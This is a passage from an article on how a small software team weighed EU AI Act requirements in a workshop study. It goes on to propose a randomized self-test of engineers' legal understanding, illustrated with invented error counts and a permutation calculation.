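| Write technical documentation | Its value beyond compliance was "negligible" | Draw diagrams of the software's architecture |
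| Run a formal risk management process | It would serve auditors more than developers | Update the existing process |
| Govern the data | They trained no models and couldn't tell what applied to them | Draw a diagram of the data flow |

The staff valued requirements that helped users or themselves. Before the team had logs, it relied on customers' descriptions of errors, which were often incomplete. One engineer said, "Now we can trace exactly what happened." Documentation and formal risk management fell in the high-effort, low-impact part of the chart, which the researchers called the "Money Pit". The developers already looked for risks when they tested and reviewed code, so writing up a formal process seemed like extra work for someone else's benefit.

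This is understandable, but regulators and customers need records because they can't watch developers think about risk. In the Amsterdam interviews, bank and retail staff could not reconstruct their tests for an auditor because nobody had kept records. A governance officer could make the task more useful by asking for a document that a new colleague would need on their first day, then adding whatever else Annex IV requires.

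A team that is enthusiastic about a requirement may still fail to meet it, so someone has to check the finished work against the law. For example, developers who install a logging tool to find errors might delete the logs after 30 days, but the Act's 2024 text requires providers of high-risk systems to keep them for at least six months.

Data governance was a different problem, one that a workshop can't solve, because the staff didn't know what the rule meant for a company that builds on other companies' models. A workshop also can't supply the simplified documentation form they were waiting for. The Act promised this form to small companies, but it was still missing 18 months after the Act became law.

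After the workshop, one participant saw governance "less like a necessary evil". Seven of the eight participants still agreed that governance competed with product quality for time and money. Their answers were not anonymous and went to a colleague whose job was to promote compliance, which may have made them more positive. The researchers followed the work for eight weeks and did not test whether anyone could apply the Act more accurately. No lawyer took part in the workshop, so it provides little evidence about how engineers and lawyers work together.

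### A test that a team can run on itself

A company can measure its team's understanding without waiting for better studies, by using past decisions such as adding a data source or launching in a new country. For example, a company with 12 engineers might collect 20 such cases.

1. Someone outside the team describes each case in about 150 words, using only what people knew at the time and leaving out what they decided.
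2. Two lawyers separately decide whether each plan is lawful under current law and name the fact that settles it. They disagree on four cases, which the company sets aside as unclear. The other 16 form two sets of eight, each with four lawful and four unlawful plans.
3. The engineers answer the first set alone, without a chatbot. They also name the deciding fact and say whether they would have asked a lawyer.
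4. An interviewer goes through every wrong answer with the engineer before revealing the right one, to find out what caused it.
5. Six engineers, chosen by lot, take a course. All 12 then answer the second set, and the other six take the course afterwards.

In one case, a colleague wants to predict who will resign by using delivery drivers' locations, which the company collected to plan routes. One engineer calls this lawful because the company already has the data, and can't say what purpose limitation requires. Another explains purpose limitation correctly but overlooks the sentence saying that the data was collected to plan routes. Both answer wrongly, but only the first needs to learn the rule.

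Each group of six gives 48 answers per round. The table shows the invented numbers of errors.

| Cause of the error | What the interview shows | Trained group, before and after | Other group, first and second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Didn't know the rule | The engineer can't say what it requires | 8 → 1 | 7 → 6 |
| Missed the deciding fact | The engineer knows the rule but overlooks what triggers it | 6 → 5 | 5 → 4 |
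| Misread the case | The engineer pictured a different situation | 3 → 1 | 3 → 2 |
| Would go ahead anyway | The engineer knows the plan is unlawful but expects the team to do it | 2 → 2 | 2 → 2 |
| All errors | | 19 → 9 | 17 → 14 |

The trained group gained ten correct answers. The other group gained three, perhaps through practice or because the second set was easier, so the course seems to account for about seven of the ten. Almost all of that gain came from engineers who had not known a rule. The course had no measurable effect on those who missed the deciding fact, so the company should have them practise on more cases instead of repeating the lecture. The engineers who would go ahead anyway need a manager who supports them when they delay a launch.

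Twelve people are few, but the random choice makes it possible to check whether luck could explain the difference. Suppose the trained engineers improved by 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 answers, and the others by 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. There are 924 ways to choose six people out of 12. To match the trained group's total of ten, a group must contain the three people who improved most and any three of the six who improved by one, which gives 20 ways:

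20 / 924 = 0.022

If the course had no effect, the lottery would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time.

The company should also count separately the unlawful plans that engineers approved and the lawful plans they rejected, because engineers frightened by a course may reject every plan and still score four out of eight. On the four unclear cases, the best sign of understanding is that an engineer would ask a lawyer.

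Before starting, the team should ask its lawyers how to store the results, because a list of past decisions marked "unlawful" could end up in court. If the lawyers find that one of those decisions is still in effect, the company has to deal with it straight away, whatever the engineers answered.
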